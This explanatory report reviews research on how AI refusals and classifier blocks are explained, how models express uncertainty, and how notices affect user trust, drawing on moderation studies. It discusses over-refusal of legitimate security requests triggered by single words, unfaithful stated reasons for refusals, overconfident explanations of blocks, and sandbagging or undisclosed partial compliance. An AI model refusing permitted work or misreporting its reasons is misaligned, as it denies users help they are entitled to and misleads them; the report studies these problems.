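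Petridis and colleagues then checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that described it, and asked in a separate query what number that word represented. If a model turned 20% into "unlikely" and "unlikely" back into 25%, the error was 5 points. A model that always answered 50% would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average error in points |
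|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The large models did well, but four of the small ones did worse than they would have by ignoring the question. If a company uses a cheap, small model to write its messages, the model could easily replace a measured figure, such as the 16% of flagged requests that are prohibited in the invented traffic, with a word that suggests a very different one. The company can avoid this by having the model copy the figure.

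Older models were further from human usage. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from people's for 12 of 17 expressions, and that the medians for "likely" differed by 15 points. They also gave GPT-4 sample measurements and asked it to pick the phrase that best described the probability of a further measurement falling in a given range. It did better than chance but was far from fully consistent.

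All these tests measure how a model interprets a word or matches it to data it has been given. They don't show whether the model uses the word appropriately when it is unsure of its own answer. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* by having models answer quiz questions and include expressions of uncertainty. They then worked out which number for each expression best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct. For comparison, they collected human ratings of 115 expressions from earlier research.

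| Expression | GPT-4o, fitted to correct answers | People's reading |
|---|---|---|
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

These gaps are very large, but the zero for "likely" doesn't mean that GPT-4o uses the word for things that can't happen. The fitted values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers stretched them to fill the scale. If so, the zero means only that "likely" ranked lowest among those expressions. Duan and colleagues also fitted the values to only a few hundred answers, all from one older model on one set of science questions.

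A simpler result from the same study is more convincing. The researchers scored models' answers by what people take their hedging words to mean. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, which scored 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. So a model's hedges usually carry some information about whether it is right, but a reader can't count on this for a new kind of question. Neither Duan and colleagues nor Petridis and colleagues tested whether it holds when a model judges if a request is prohibited.

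### When a model explains its own refusal

A refusal can also mislead by giving the wrong reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the decision. A model can refuse because of one alarming word and then cite public safety, a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports that mistaken refusals often have this kind of cause. Words such as "bomb", "gun" or "toxic" can trigger a refusal even in a question about history. To find the responsible words in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the researchers used attribution methods instead of asking the model for its reasons. These methods estimate how much each word contributed to the result. The simplest of the three, which removes a word and measures what changes, identified the responsible words with 71% accuracy, and the best reached 82%. If the word "exploit" caused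 the refusal of the engineer's request, a method like this would have a good chance of identifying it, while the model's own explanation might never mention it.

One way to test a stated reason is to remove the problem it names and see whether the decision changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models that chose between short profiles and gave a reason for ruling one out. In one case, the model had to pick which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected one film, giving as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not make it switch.

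The results were mixed. In the main comparison, with three models and four candidates per question, when only one of the two sentences made the model switch, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But the effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six candidates per question. The strongest finding was that even a sentence irrelevant to the stated reason changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had named than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain what the model had called missing.

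The method would also work on refusals, although choosing between films is very different from refusing a request, and commercial models are much larger than the ones Rastogi tested. Suppose a model declines to write the exploit because the engineer has not shown that she owns the server. A researcher could add "I own this server" to her request and, in a separate trial, add an irrelevant detail, such as the server's operating system. If only the ownership sentence changed the result, the stated reason probably mattered. If neither addition did, the test would be inconclusive, because the model might reasonably not accept her claim without proof.

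Companies could also try to train models to explain their refusals better. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to explain which role-playing instructions would change whether it refuses. One instruction presented the user as an assistant at a children's homework programme. There were too few examples to learn from, because safety training had made refusals so stable that an instruction almost never turned an answer into a refusal. The trained model never learned to predict that change. Training of this kind needs borderline cases, where small changes to the context affect whether the model refuses and where a user would most want a reliable explanation.

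### When a model explains a classifier's block

All of this concerns a model explaining its own decision. When a request is blocked, a separate classifier makes the decision. Li and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 2% of requests that a filter outside the model had stopped, because the model had written nothing.

A model may still end up explaining such a block. When a classifier flags the engineer's request to Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 takes over, she might ask Opus why. A developer might also use a model to turn the API's bare "cyber" category into a friendlier message. Unless someone passes on the classifier's result, the model has no score, threshold or record of which text triggered the classifier, so its explanation can only be a guess based on the conversation.

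The guess could be right, since a model and a classifier may both react to the word "exploit". But sometimes the trigger is in a web page or an old file the user has forgotten, and a model that sees only her latest message will then look for the cause in the wrong place. Its explanation would probably sound equally fluent whether it was right or wrong. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which models that disowned text someone else had inserted into their answers tended to give stock reasons, which differed between model families.

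The model's explanation may also sound much more certain than the classifier's judgment was. A company that sets a very low threshold blocks even requests that it considers very unlikely to be prohibited. If a model then explains the block in the style that Li and colleagues observed, it will tell an almost certainly innocent user that her request was harmful, a claim that the classifier's output doesn't support and the company doesn't believe.

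When a separate system blocks a request, the language model shouldn't present its own reading of the request as the reason. It could accurately write, "A separate system stopped this request under the cybersecurity policy. I can't see why." If the company gives the model more information, such as the source of the flagged text or the measured share of similar flags that are correct, the model can pass that on, preferably with the number unchanged. It can also suggest which part of the request might have caused the block, if it says that this is a guess.

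Rastogi's test would also need to change here. To check a proposed reason for a block, the company has to edit the request and rerun the classifier, because asking the explaining model again would only show whether it repeats its guess. The attribution methods in *Beyond Over-Refusal* could be applied to the classifier in the same way, and might provide a better basis for an explanation than anything a language model could work out from the conversation. But if their accuracy were similar to the 82% on Llama, they would still point to the wrong words fairly often.

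### What developers ask a model to say

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, requires the model to follow users' and developers' instructions except in "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). Safe completion means meeting the user's underlying need while leaving out the harmful details. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has a level of authority, and that hard safety limits outrank what the user wants. These rules determine when the model should decline. How sure it should sound is a separate question.

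Anthropic addresses openness more directly in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes its passage on declining and calls it a good rule for people too. Claude may withhold its reasons if it considers this prudent, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". If it helps only in part, it should make clear where it falls short "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

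Under this rule, Claude could not use partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, even though their participants preferred it to every other way of declining. The conflict is partly about wording, because a model can give general information and also say that it has left out the details. Zheng and colleagues did not test that combination. The closest strategy they tested was redirection, which declines openly and then offers something related. It was not much more popular than an explained refusal, so partial compliance may have appealed to users partly because they didn't realise the chatbot was declining.

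Anthropic's passage requires Claude to disclose that it is declining, but not how uncertain the decision was. "I won't help with this" would satisfy the requirement, even for a borderline request. The rule also covers only what Claude itself writes. Through the API, a classifier can still send the engineer's request to a weaker model without anyone telling her. Claude has not sandbagged in that case, because the weaker model may be answering as well as it can, but she still gets a worse answer and has no reason to suspect it.

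## Explanations and trust in automated content moderation

Social media companies have used classifiers to remove posts for years, so there is far more research on people who had a post removed than on people who had a chatbot request blocked. In both cases, software classifies a text as breaking a rule, and the writer may get a notice with a reason, a notice without one, or no notice. Unlike a post, which is meant for an audience, the engineer's request was private, and she needed the answer for her work.

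The studies use three terms that are easy to confuse. An explanation states why a moderator removed something. Transparency is how much truthful and useful information a platform gives about its decisions, although surveys and experiments usually measure only how well informed people feel. Perceived fairness includes outcome fairness, which is whether people think the decision was right, and procedural fairness, which is whether they think the moderator reached it properly, for example by treating everyone alike. The engineer could consider Anthropic's procedure reasonable and still think it got her request wrong.

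A notice can answer three different questions about a decision:

- Who decided? It could be a person, a program or both.
- Why? The answer could be a rule, or the part of the text that broke it.
- How surely? This is how likely the decision is to be right.

A user who reads "An automated system stopped this request under our cybersecurity policy" learns what made the decision and roughly why. Adding "Of every 100 requests flagged like yours, 16 break our rules" lets the user see how certain the judgment is. Studies often don't separate these kinds of information. For example, an experiment that changes the moderator from a person to an algorithm may also change how reliable participants think the decision is, because many people expect software to misjudge context.

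### People who lost a post

Each Reddit community has its own rules and volunteer moderators, who often use bots to enforce those rules. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 people whose posts had recently been removed. The researchers collected random posts, waited at least three hours, and privately messaged users whose posts moderators had removed. About 60% of participants disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed. Reddit did not automatically notify people of removals, and 42% had not noticed theirs until the researchers wrote to them.

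Participants who received an explanation considered the removal fairer. The table compares explanations with other factors. Each figure is a standardized coefficient, which is roughly like a correlation (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) after allowing for age, education, gender and history on Reddit.

| Factor | Relation to perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Received an explanation | +0.38 |
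| Had expected the removal | +0.33 |
| Had noticed the removal before the survey | +0.27 |
| The explanation contained new information | +0.20 |
| Considered the rules clear | +0.17 |
| Spent more time writing the post | −0.12 |
| A human or a bot gave the explanation | −0.02 (not significant) |

The figures come from four separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. Explanations were much less strongly associated with whether people expected to post in the community again (+0.09).

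Whether an explanation contained new information mattered more than who gave it. This is a problem for Anthropic's API explanation, because the engineer already knows that an exploit could enable cyber harm. She may not know that the block was automatic or that such blocks are sometimes mistaken.

Reading the rules beforehand may not make a removal seem fairer either. In the survey's regression, people who had read the community's rules before posting considered the removal less fair (coefficient −0.31), although the paper's abstract states the opposite. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that some of these people found the rules subjective or too hard to follow, while others believed they had obeyed them. The engineer would be in a similar position if she had checked Anthropic's policy before sending her request.

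The survey cannot show that explanations made removals seem fairer. Moderators may explain more often when a violation is obvious, or communities that explain removals may be better run in other ways. Only 8.2% of the people contacted responded, and they may have been unusually angry or patient.

Two larger studies measured users' later behaviour. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed, whether the explanation came from a human or a bot. The UF Warrington College of Business reports a similar result from more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and wrote better posts, judged partly by other users' votes. Both effects were stronger when the removal was explained.

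This is probably because explanations teach people the rules, but someone blocked by mistake has no rule to learn. If the engineer triggered fewer classifiers after reading an explanation, she might have found a clearer way to describe her work, or she might have stopped asking for help with legitimate tests. A company that judged its notices only by counting later removals couldn't distinguish these outcomes, and could count an innocent user's withdrawal as a success.

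### Fair treatment and later rule-breaking

Researchers who study courts and the police have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they consider the procedure fair. Descriptions of this theory, known as procedural justice, usually list four elements of fairness: a chance to give one's side, neutral and openly explained decisions, respectful treatment, and authorities who seem to mean well.

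Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, tested the theory with Twitter's help. They invited users to take a survey if, in Twitter's judgment, they had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm within the past 30 days. Twitter had required these users to delete the post themselves before using their accounts again. Of the 186,405 who saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey and 6,385 finished it. According to Twitter's records, 22% broke a rule in the next 90 days.

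Participants judged the fairness of the process as a whole and rated seven aspects of it. The researchers calculated how strongly each aspect correlated with overall fairness:

| Aspect of the process | Correlation with overall fairness |
|---|---|
| Twitter treated me with respect | 0.64 |
| I understand why Twitter asked me to remove the post | 0.61 |
| Twitter considers my feedback about its rules | 0.58 |
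| Twitter considered my point of view | 0.55 |
| Twitter clearly explained why it did not allow the post | 0.52 |
| Twitter treats everyone the same | 0.49 |
| Twitter let me give my point of view | 0.42 |

Feeling respected was the factor most strongly related to fairness, even though no employee had spoken to these people, so the wording of an automatic message may affect whether they feel respected. Understanding the reason was somewhat more strongly related to fairness than receiving a clear explanation.

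In a model of all these judgments, the seven aspects together predicted overall fairness better (0.52) than agreement with Twitter's decision did (0.35). This suggests a company can keep some goodwill among people who think it made a mistake. But the participants gave all these ratings in one survey, and someone angry at Twitter may have rated it low on everything.

People who considered the process fair were less likely to break a rule again, but the relation was very weak, with a coefficient of −0.05 (−0.07 in the paper's diagram). Past violations were more strongly related to reoffending, at 0.13, and the whole model explained just 3% of the variation. A company that improved its notices could make many people feel better treated without noticeably changing their later behaviour.

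Twitter also counts its own judgments as correct in its records. About a third of the people who answered a question about their motives said they had thought their post was appropriate. Katsaros and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that people don't know the rules, but some of these people may have been right.

### A reason or a link to the rules

An experiment can separate the effect of a notice from the circumstances in which moderators choose to send it. *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports one with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant saw a social media post containing either profanity or hate speech, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a man with a common local name, such as John, or an algorithm called ModerHate.

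The notice had three versions. The first stated only that the post had broken the platform's rules, the second added a working link to those rules, and the third gave the specific reason, profanity or hate speech. Participants then rated the decision and the moderator on seven-point scales. The table shows how the link and the specific reason changed the ratings compared with the first version, when the algorithm had removed the profane post.

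| Rating | Link to the rules | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | +0.04 | +0.41* |
| Outcome fairness | −0.28* | −0.05 |
| Procedural fairness | −0.17 | +0.03 |
| Legitimacy | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Trust | −0.26* | −0.08 |

Giving a specific reason made the process seem more transparent, but it didn't make it seem fairer or increase trust. Including the link made people trust the algorithm less than they did when the notice had nothing added. The link also made the outcome seem less fair, mostly when the moderator was an algorithm, with almost no effect when it was a person.

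Participants may have felt that the platform left them to work out the reason themselves. This is a concern for Anthropic and OpenAI, which put most of their admissions of error on help and developer pages. Earlier experiments with probability scales showed that many people never open such a link. The moderation experiment suggests that a link may also annoy them, at least when it replaces a reason in the notice. It did not test a notice with both a reason and a link.

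All of these effects are small compared with the effect of participants' views of the post. They rated removing hate speech 0.92 points fairer than removing profanity, a difference over three times the effect of the link. People who agreed with the post rated its removal as less fair, whatever the notice contained. The engineer is certain that her request was legitimate, so the wording of the notice may not change her opinion of the block much.

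Jhaver and colleagues found that explanations were associated with greater perceived fairness, while Gonçalves and colleagues found no such effect. The difference may be partly due to who took part. Jhaver and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose own posts had been removed, and 37% of those who described the removal in their own words complained that the reason was unclear. The participants in Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment were bystanders who had just read a plainly offensive post, so they could easily guess why it was removed. The rest of the difference may be due to Reddit moderators' choices about when to explain a removal.

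### Human and automated moderators

Gonçalves and colleagues found that people considered the algorithm no less trustworthy or legitimate than the human moderator, and more transparent when the notice gave no reason. They had expected the algorithm to be rated lower on all three.

| Average transparency rating (out of 7) | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 4.90 | 4.66 |
| Link to the rules | 5.00 | 5.02 |
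| Specific reason | 5.26 | 5.33 |

The difference disappeared once the notice gave more information. One possible explanation is that people assume an algorithm applies a fixed rule, whereas a person who doesn't justify a decision could have made it for any reason.

In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) varied whether AI, a human or both had classified a piece of content, and whether the decision was to flag it. Some participants got no information about how the classification worked, some got an explanation, and some could also give the system feedback. Overall, people trusted AI as much as humans, but this depended on what they associated with AI. People may trust an automated decision more if they think of machines as consistent and unbiased, and less if they think machines can't understand context.

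Letting people give feedback increased their trust by making them feel that they had some control. The engineer might value a "this was a mistake" button for the same reason, although she would have no real control if nobody acted on the reports. Molina told Penn State that future research should help people understand AI as well as trust it.

The largest study of human and automated moderators comes from Reddit's records. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million removal notices sent to 9.3 million users from 2021 to 2025. They sorted the senders by username into bots, individual moderators and "modteam" accounts, which represent a community's moderators collectively. They then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each user was to have reacted in one of three ways:

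- self-censorship, a steep drop in posting;
- resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals;
- compliance, which means neither of the other two.

People who had heard from a bot were the most likely to keep posting without further trouble. Their average self-censorship score was 0.072 lower than that of people moderated by an individual and 0.085 lower than that of people moderated by a modteam account. Their compliance score was 0.045 and 0.078 higher, respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a bot's message feels less like a personal judgment. They think modteam accounts did worst because users cannot tell whether a person or a program is behind them, so an appeal seems impossible. If this is right, an unsigned notice such as OpenAI's "This content can't be shown" may discourage people more than one that names an automated system.

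However, bots and people handle different kinds of cases. About 55% of the bots' notices concerned the user's account (for example, it was too new or had too few votes from other users), compared with 18% of notices from modteam accounts and 15% from individuals. A bot can check an account's age with almost no chance of error, unlike judging whether an exploit request is dangerous. A user with a new account can also become "compliant" by waiting until it is old enough.

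Bots also did better within each type of violation, and their lead was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting errors, so the mix of violations does not fully explain their advantage. But bots may also have handled the clearer cases within each type, and someone who posts a banned link probably reacts differently from someone whose joke a moderator considered hateful. Researchers cannot tell from the records how the same person would have reacted if a different moderator had made the same removal.

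#### When longer explanations go with more resistance

Zhou and colleagues also found that longer, more elaborate notices were associated with more resistance, and this association was more than four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Notices that gave causes and reasons were associated with less resistance overall. The researchers conclude that giving reasons helps when a rule is clear and the user can correct the problem, as with formatting, but that a long justification can make a serious accusation feel worse.

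This doesn't contradict the earlier Reddit studies. Every user in this analysis had received a removal notice with some kind of explanation, so it compares different explanations with each other, not with silence. Moderators may also write more to people they expect to argue, so difficult users could be the cause of long messages. And most users had no further removals, so the differences in resistance depend on a small minority.

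Users' behaviour also differed with the type of accusation. The average compliance score was 0.88 after formatting violations and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content, a wider gap than between any two kinds of moderator. Self-censorship was 0.081 after formatting violations and 0.145 after harmful or illegal content, a slightly smaller gap than between bots and the other moderators. Part of this must be due to differences in who posts harmful content. If part of it is a reaction to the accusation itself, a company that wrongly accuses the engineer of "misuse" is more likely to drive her away than one that tells her its general models don't write exploits.

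### When the content is ambiguous

Gonçalves and colleagues used clearly offensive posts that the algorithm was right to flag. They warn that people might judge human and automated moderators differently when the right decision is less certain. An experiment led by Marie Ozanne at Cornell University, which Newswise describes, supports that warning.

In one experiment, nearly 400 people agreed to try what they believed was a new social network for sharing pictures of food, but the other users were bots controlled by the researchers. Over two days, each participant came across a comment in which one of these users harassed another, and saw that it had been moderated. The harassment was either clear or ambiguous, and the notice attributed the moderation to other users, to AI or to nobody in particular.

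When the comment was clear, people trusted all three sources about equally. When it was ambiguous, they trusted the AI's decision less than those of the other two sources and were less convinced that the moderation system was accountable, meaning that it acted in the interest of all users. The source made no significant difference to how fair or objective they considered the moderation. But with only about 65 people in each of the six groups, an experiment like this would often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

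This result matters for blocked requests because a company is most likely to need to admit doubt when the request is ambiguous. The engineer's request fits both a security test and an attack. A colleague who read it along with the notice would be in much the same position as Ozanne's participants, and would probably trust an automated decision less than a human one. If so, the company has less trust to lose by admitting doubt in such cases, since readers already suspect the software could be wrong.

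In Yadav's study of toxic comments, the classifier was often very confident about comments that divided human raters. A company that admitted doubt only when its classifier's score was close to the threshold would miss many of these cases, and readers would see a confident notice about a decision they considered doubtful.

The engineer, unlike a bystander, also knows what she intends to do with the exploit, so to her the request is unambiguous and the block is a mistake. Gonçalves and colleagues cite research in which people lost more confidence in an algorithm than in a human after seeing either make an error. She may therefore trust the classifier even less than the participants in Ozanne's experiment trusted the AI, but that experiment can't confirm this.

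Replacing the classifier with a person might not satisfy users. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared how 863 registered users, an AI system and professional moderators judged the same real comments from an American publisher's website. The comments involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or the exposure of private information. Users would have published about two-thirds of them, and their choices were closer to the AI's than to the professionals'. Disagreement was greatest over hate speech, where context and values matter most.

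The comparison is slightly uneven, because the AI decided only whether a comment should appear before or after a professional reviewed it, while the professionals made the final decision. Still, people who prefer a human moderator in principle may not prefer the decisions professional moderators make. If the engineer learned that a trained reviewer had confirmed her block, she might find the procedure fairer but the outcome just as wrong.

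### Why the studies disagree about automated moderators

The studies look more consistent once one considers whose reactions they measured and how.

| Study | People | Method | Effect of an automated moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jhaver and colleagues | Lost a post | Survey | None on perceived fairness |
| Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert | Lost a post | Records | None on later behaviour |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost a post | Records | More compliance, less self-censorship |
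| Gonçalves and colleagues | Bystanders | Experiment | Seems more transparent if no reason is given |
| Molina and Sundar | Users judging a classification | Experiment | None on trust overall |
| Ozanne's experiment | Bystanders | Experiment | Less trust if the comment is ambiguous |

None of the experiments found that people distrust automated moderators in general. Ozanne's experiment found distrust only where the right answer was unclear, a condition that Gonçalves and colleagues deliberately avoided. The experiments give better evidence about causes than the Reddit studies, in which moderators, not researchers, decided who got which notice. But the experiments measured the opinions of people who had lost nothing, while the Reddit studies involved people with something at stake.

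Users' behaviour also doesn't always reflect their opinion of moderation. On Twitter, feeling fairly treated was only weakly related to breaking fewer rules. On Reddit, people moderated by bots kept posting more than others did, but Zhou and colleagues had no data on whether those people trusted the bots. A user may keep posting after a bot's decision because she considers it fair, or because she doesn't take it seriously.

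### Nobody seems to have tested stated confidence

These studies cover who made the decision and why. No published experiment appears to have varied the classifier confidence stated in a notice and measured how people reacted when their own post or request was blocked. Ozanne's experiment comes closest, but it varied how ambiguous the comment was and did not tell participants how reliable the decision was. The chatbot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, described earlier, measured reactions to refusals, but none of those refusals expressed uncertainty.

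To test the effect of stating doubt, researchers could ask people to complete a realistic task with a chatbot, block some of their requests, and randomly assign which notice each person sees. One group would see only that an automated system had stopped the request. A second would also read that such systems sometimes stop permitted requests, and a third would read what share of similar flags are correct. The reason and the policy area would stay the same in all three, so any difference between the groups would come from the stated doubt.

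The researchers would need to include both mistaken and correct blocks. If the notice with the measured share lowered trust equally in both cases, it would have made people more sceptical without helping them recognise mistakes. If trust fell mainly after mistaken blocks, the notice would have brought trust closer to how reliable each decision was. Researchers could also count how many people in each group reworded the request, appealed or gave up, since opinions alone are a poor guide to what people do.

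The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Gonçalves and colleagues found that a link to the rules lowered trust by 0.26 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size requires about 400 people per group, or 1,200 for three notices. Testing mistaken and correct blocks separately would double that to 2,400, still fewer than Gonçalves and colleagues recruited.

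## Whether admitting doubt lowers trust

If a company tells a user that it may have blocked her by mistake, she may trust its system less. Whether this is a bad result depends on how accurate the system is. If most of its flags are wrong, she ought to trust them less.

### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system is. Suppose a company blocks 100 requests, of which only 16 broke its rules, and tries two notices. The confident notice reads, "We found a violation of our rules," and the candid one adds that many blocks like this are mistakes. A user accepts a block if she believes her request broke the rules.

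| Invented responses | Confident notice | Candid notice |
|---|---|---|
| Users who accept a correct block | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Users who accept a mistaken block | 70 of 84 | 20 of 84 |
| Users who judge their block correctly | 28 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

More people trust the confident notice, with 84 accepting their blocks compared with 32 for the candid notice. But 70 of those 84 wrongly believe they broke a rule and have little reason to appeal, so the confident notice raises trust while making it less warranted.

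Researchers measure trust by asking people for ratings or by watching what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) calls the attitude "trust" and the behaviour "reliance", and cites warnings against treating people's dependence on a system as proof that it deserves their trust. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measures whether reliance is appropriate by dividing the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.05 for the confident notice and 3.15 for the candid one.

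Users' trust ratings may not match how much they rely on an AI system. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows which claims in an AI system's answer have evidence behind them. The 26 participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than they did with an ordinary interface, but relied on it about as much. A study this small could easily have missed a change in reliance. Trust ratings also may not reflect whether an explanation is sound. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which each person saw only genuine or only unfaithful explanations, and both groups trusted the answers equally.

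### Doubt about facts and figures

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites the philosopher O'Neill, who suggests that openness could build trust instead. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

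In the first experiment, participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated the number and the people who had produced it.

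The table combines the four experiments and shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's average was from that of people who read no admission of uncertainty. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | With a range | With a sentence admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
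| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The sentence lowered trust much more than the range did, perhaps because readers could imagine an error of any size. In both formats, trust in the source fell less than trust in the number. The researchers point out that lower trust in the number can be reasonable if people had not realised it was uncertain.

In the second experiment, halving or doubling the stated range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. Hedging with a single word had no effect. People who read "an estimated 116,000" considered the number no more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did.

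The researchers also surveyed 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate made it seem slightly more uncertain but did not significantly affect trust in the rate or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, a range of 10–34% lowered trust in this number by 0.15 points, and a sentence admitting uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points, and a second study with 2,309 people in the UK did not find this effect. Neither format increased trust in either study, so the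 results do not support O'Neill's hope, but the losses of trust were small.

### Credibility once the outcome is known

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017, 2018) studied how a forecaster's credibility changes when an event the forecaster considered improbable occurs. Participants judged the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been "20%" or "10–30%" than if it had been "unlikely". Before participants knew the outcome, the format of the forecast made no significant difference to credibility.

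Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected that an apparent preference for numerical forecasts was not general, because all the forecasts had turned out badly. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial advisor about whether a stock would rise substantially. The advisor called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". Participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the advisor.

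| Forecast | What happened | More credible format |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or 20% | Stock rose | Number |
| "Unlikely" or 20% | Stock fell | Word |
| "Likely" or 70% | Either | No significant difference |

"Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so a forecast of "unlikely" seems more wrong than one of "20%" if the event happens and more right if it doesn't. Both differences were large (0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations), and neither format was better overall. But accuracy mattered most. Advisors whose forecasts came true had an average credibility score of 6.97, compared with 3.92 for the others.

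*Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, by Jenkins and Harris, describes another experiment with 436 people. It compared phrases that draw attention to the chance that an event will happen with phrases that draw attention to the chance that it won't. When a probable flood did not happen, an expert who had given it a "good chance" lost more credibility than one who had called it "not entirely definite". Part of the extra loss may be due to a more confident forecast, because people in a pilot study took "good chance" to mean 80% and "not entirely definite" to mean 70%. When an improbable flood did happen, the choice of phrase had no significant effect on the loss of credibility.

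### AI systems that state their confidence

Experiments with AI systems can measure behaviour as well as ratings, because participants use the system's advice to answer questions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no information about uncertainty, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words.

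Participants who saw the single score agreed with the AI slightly less often than those who saw no score (65.7% versus 67.4% of the time). Their own answers were no more accurate, but they were less confident in them. Highlighting individual words raised agreement to 73.0%, also without improving accuracy. The scores may have helped little because they came from the model itself, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

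Even reliable confidence scores may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy. Their decisions were no better, because when answers had the same score, people could not tell which were right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) gives another reason, which is that people in its study struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about.

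In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people trusted an AI more when its stated confidence was well calibrated. They adopted its suggestions 59% of the time in that case, compared with 46% when its stated confidence was too high and 45% when it was too low.

Stating doubt in words has had better results. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems".

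| Measure | No doubt | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wanted to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Only the version that expressed doubt in the first person differed significantly from the version that expressed none. It made people less willing to use the system but hardly changed how competent and honest they believed it was.

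First-person doubt about the answer raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, while the share fell only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. The researchers had assigned the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people check. The gain also depended on how inaccurate the AI was, since people who never saw its answers did best, with 74.2% correct.

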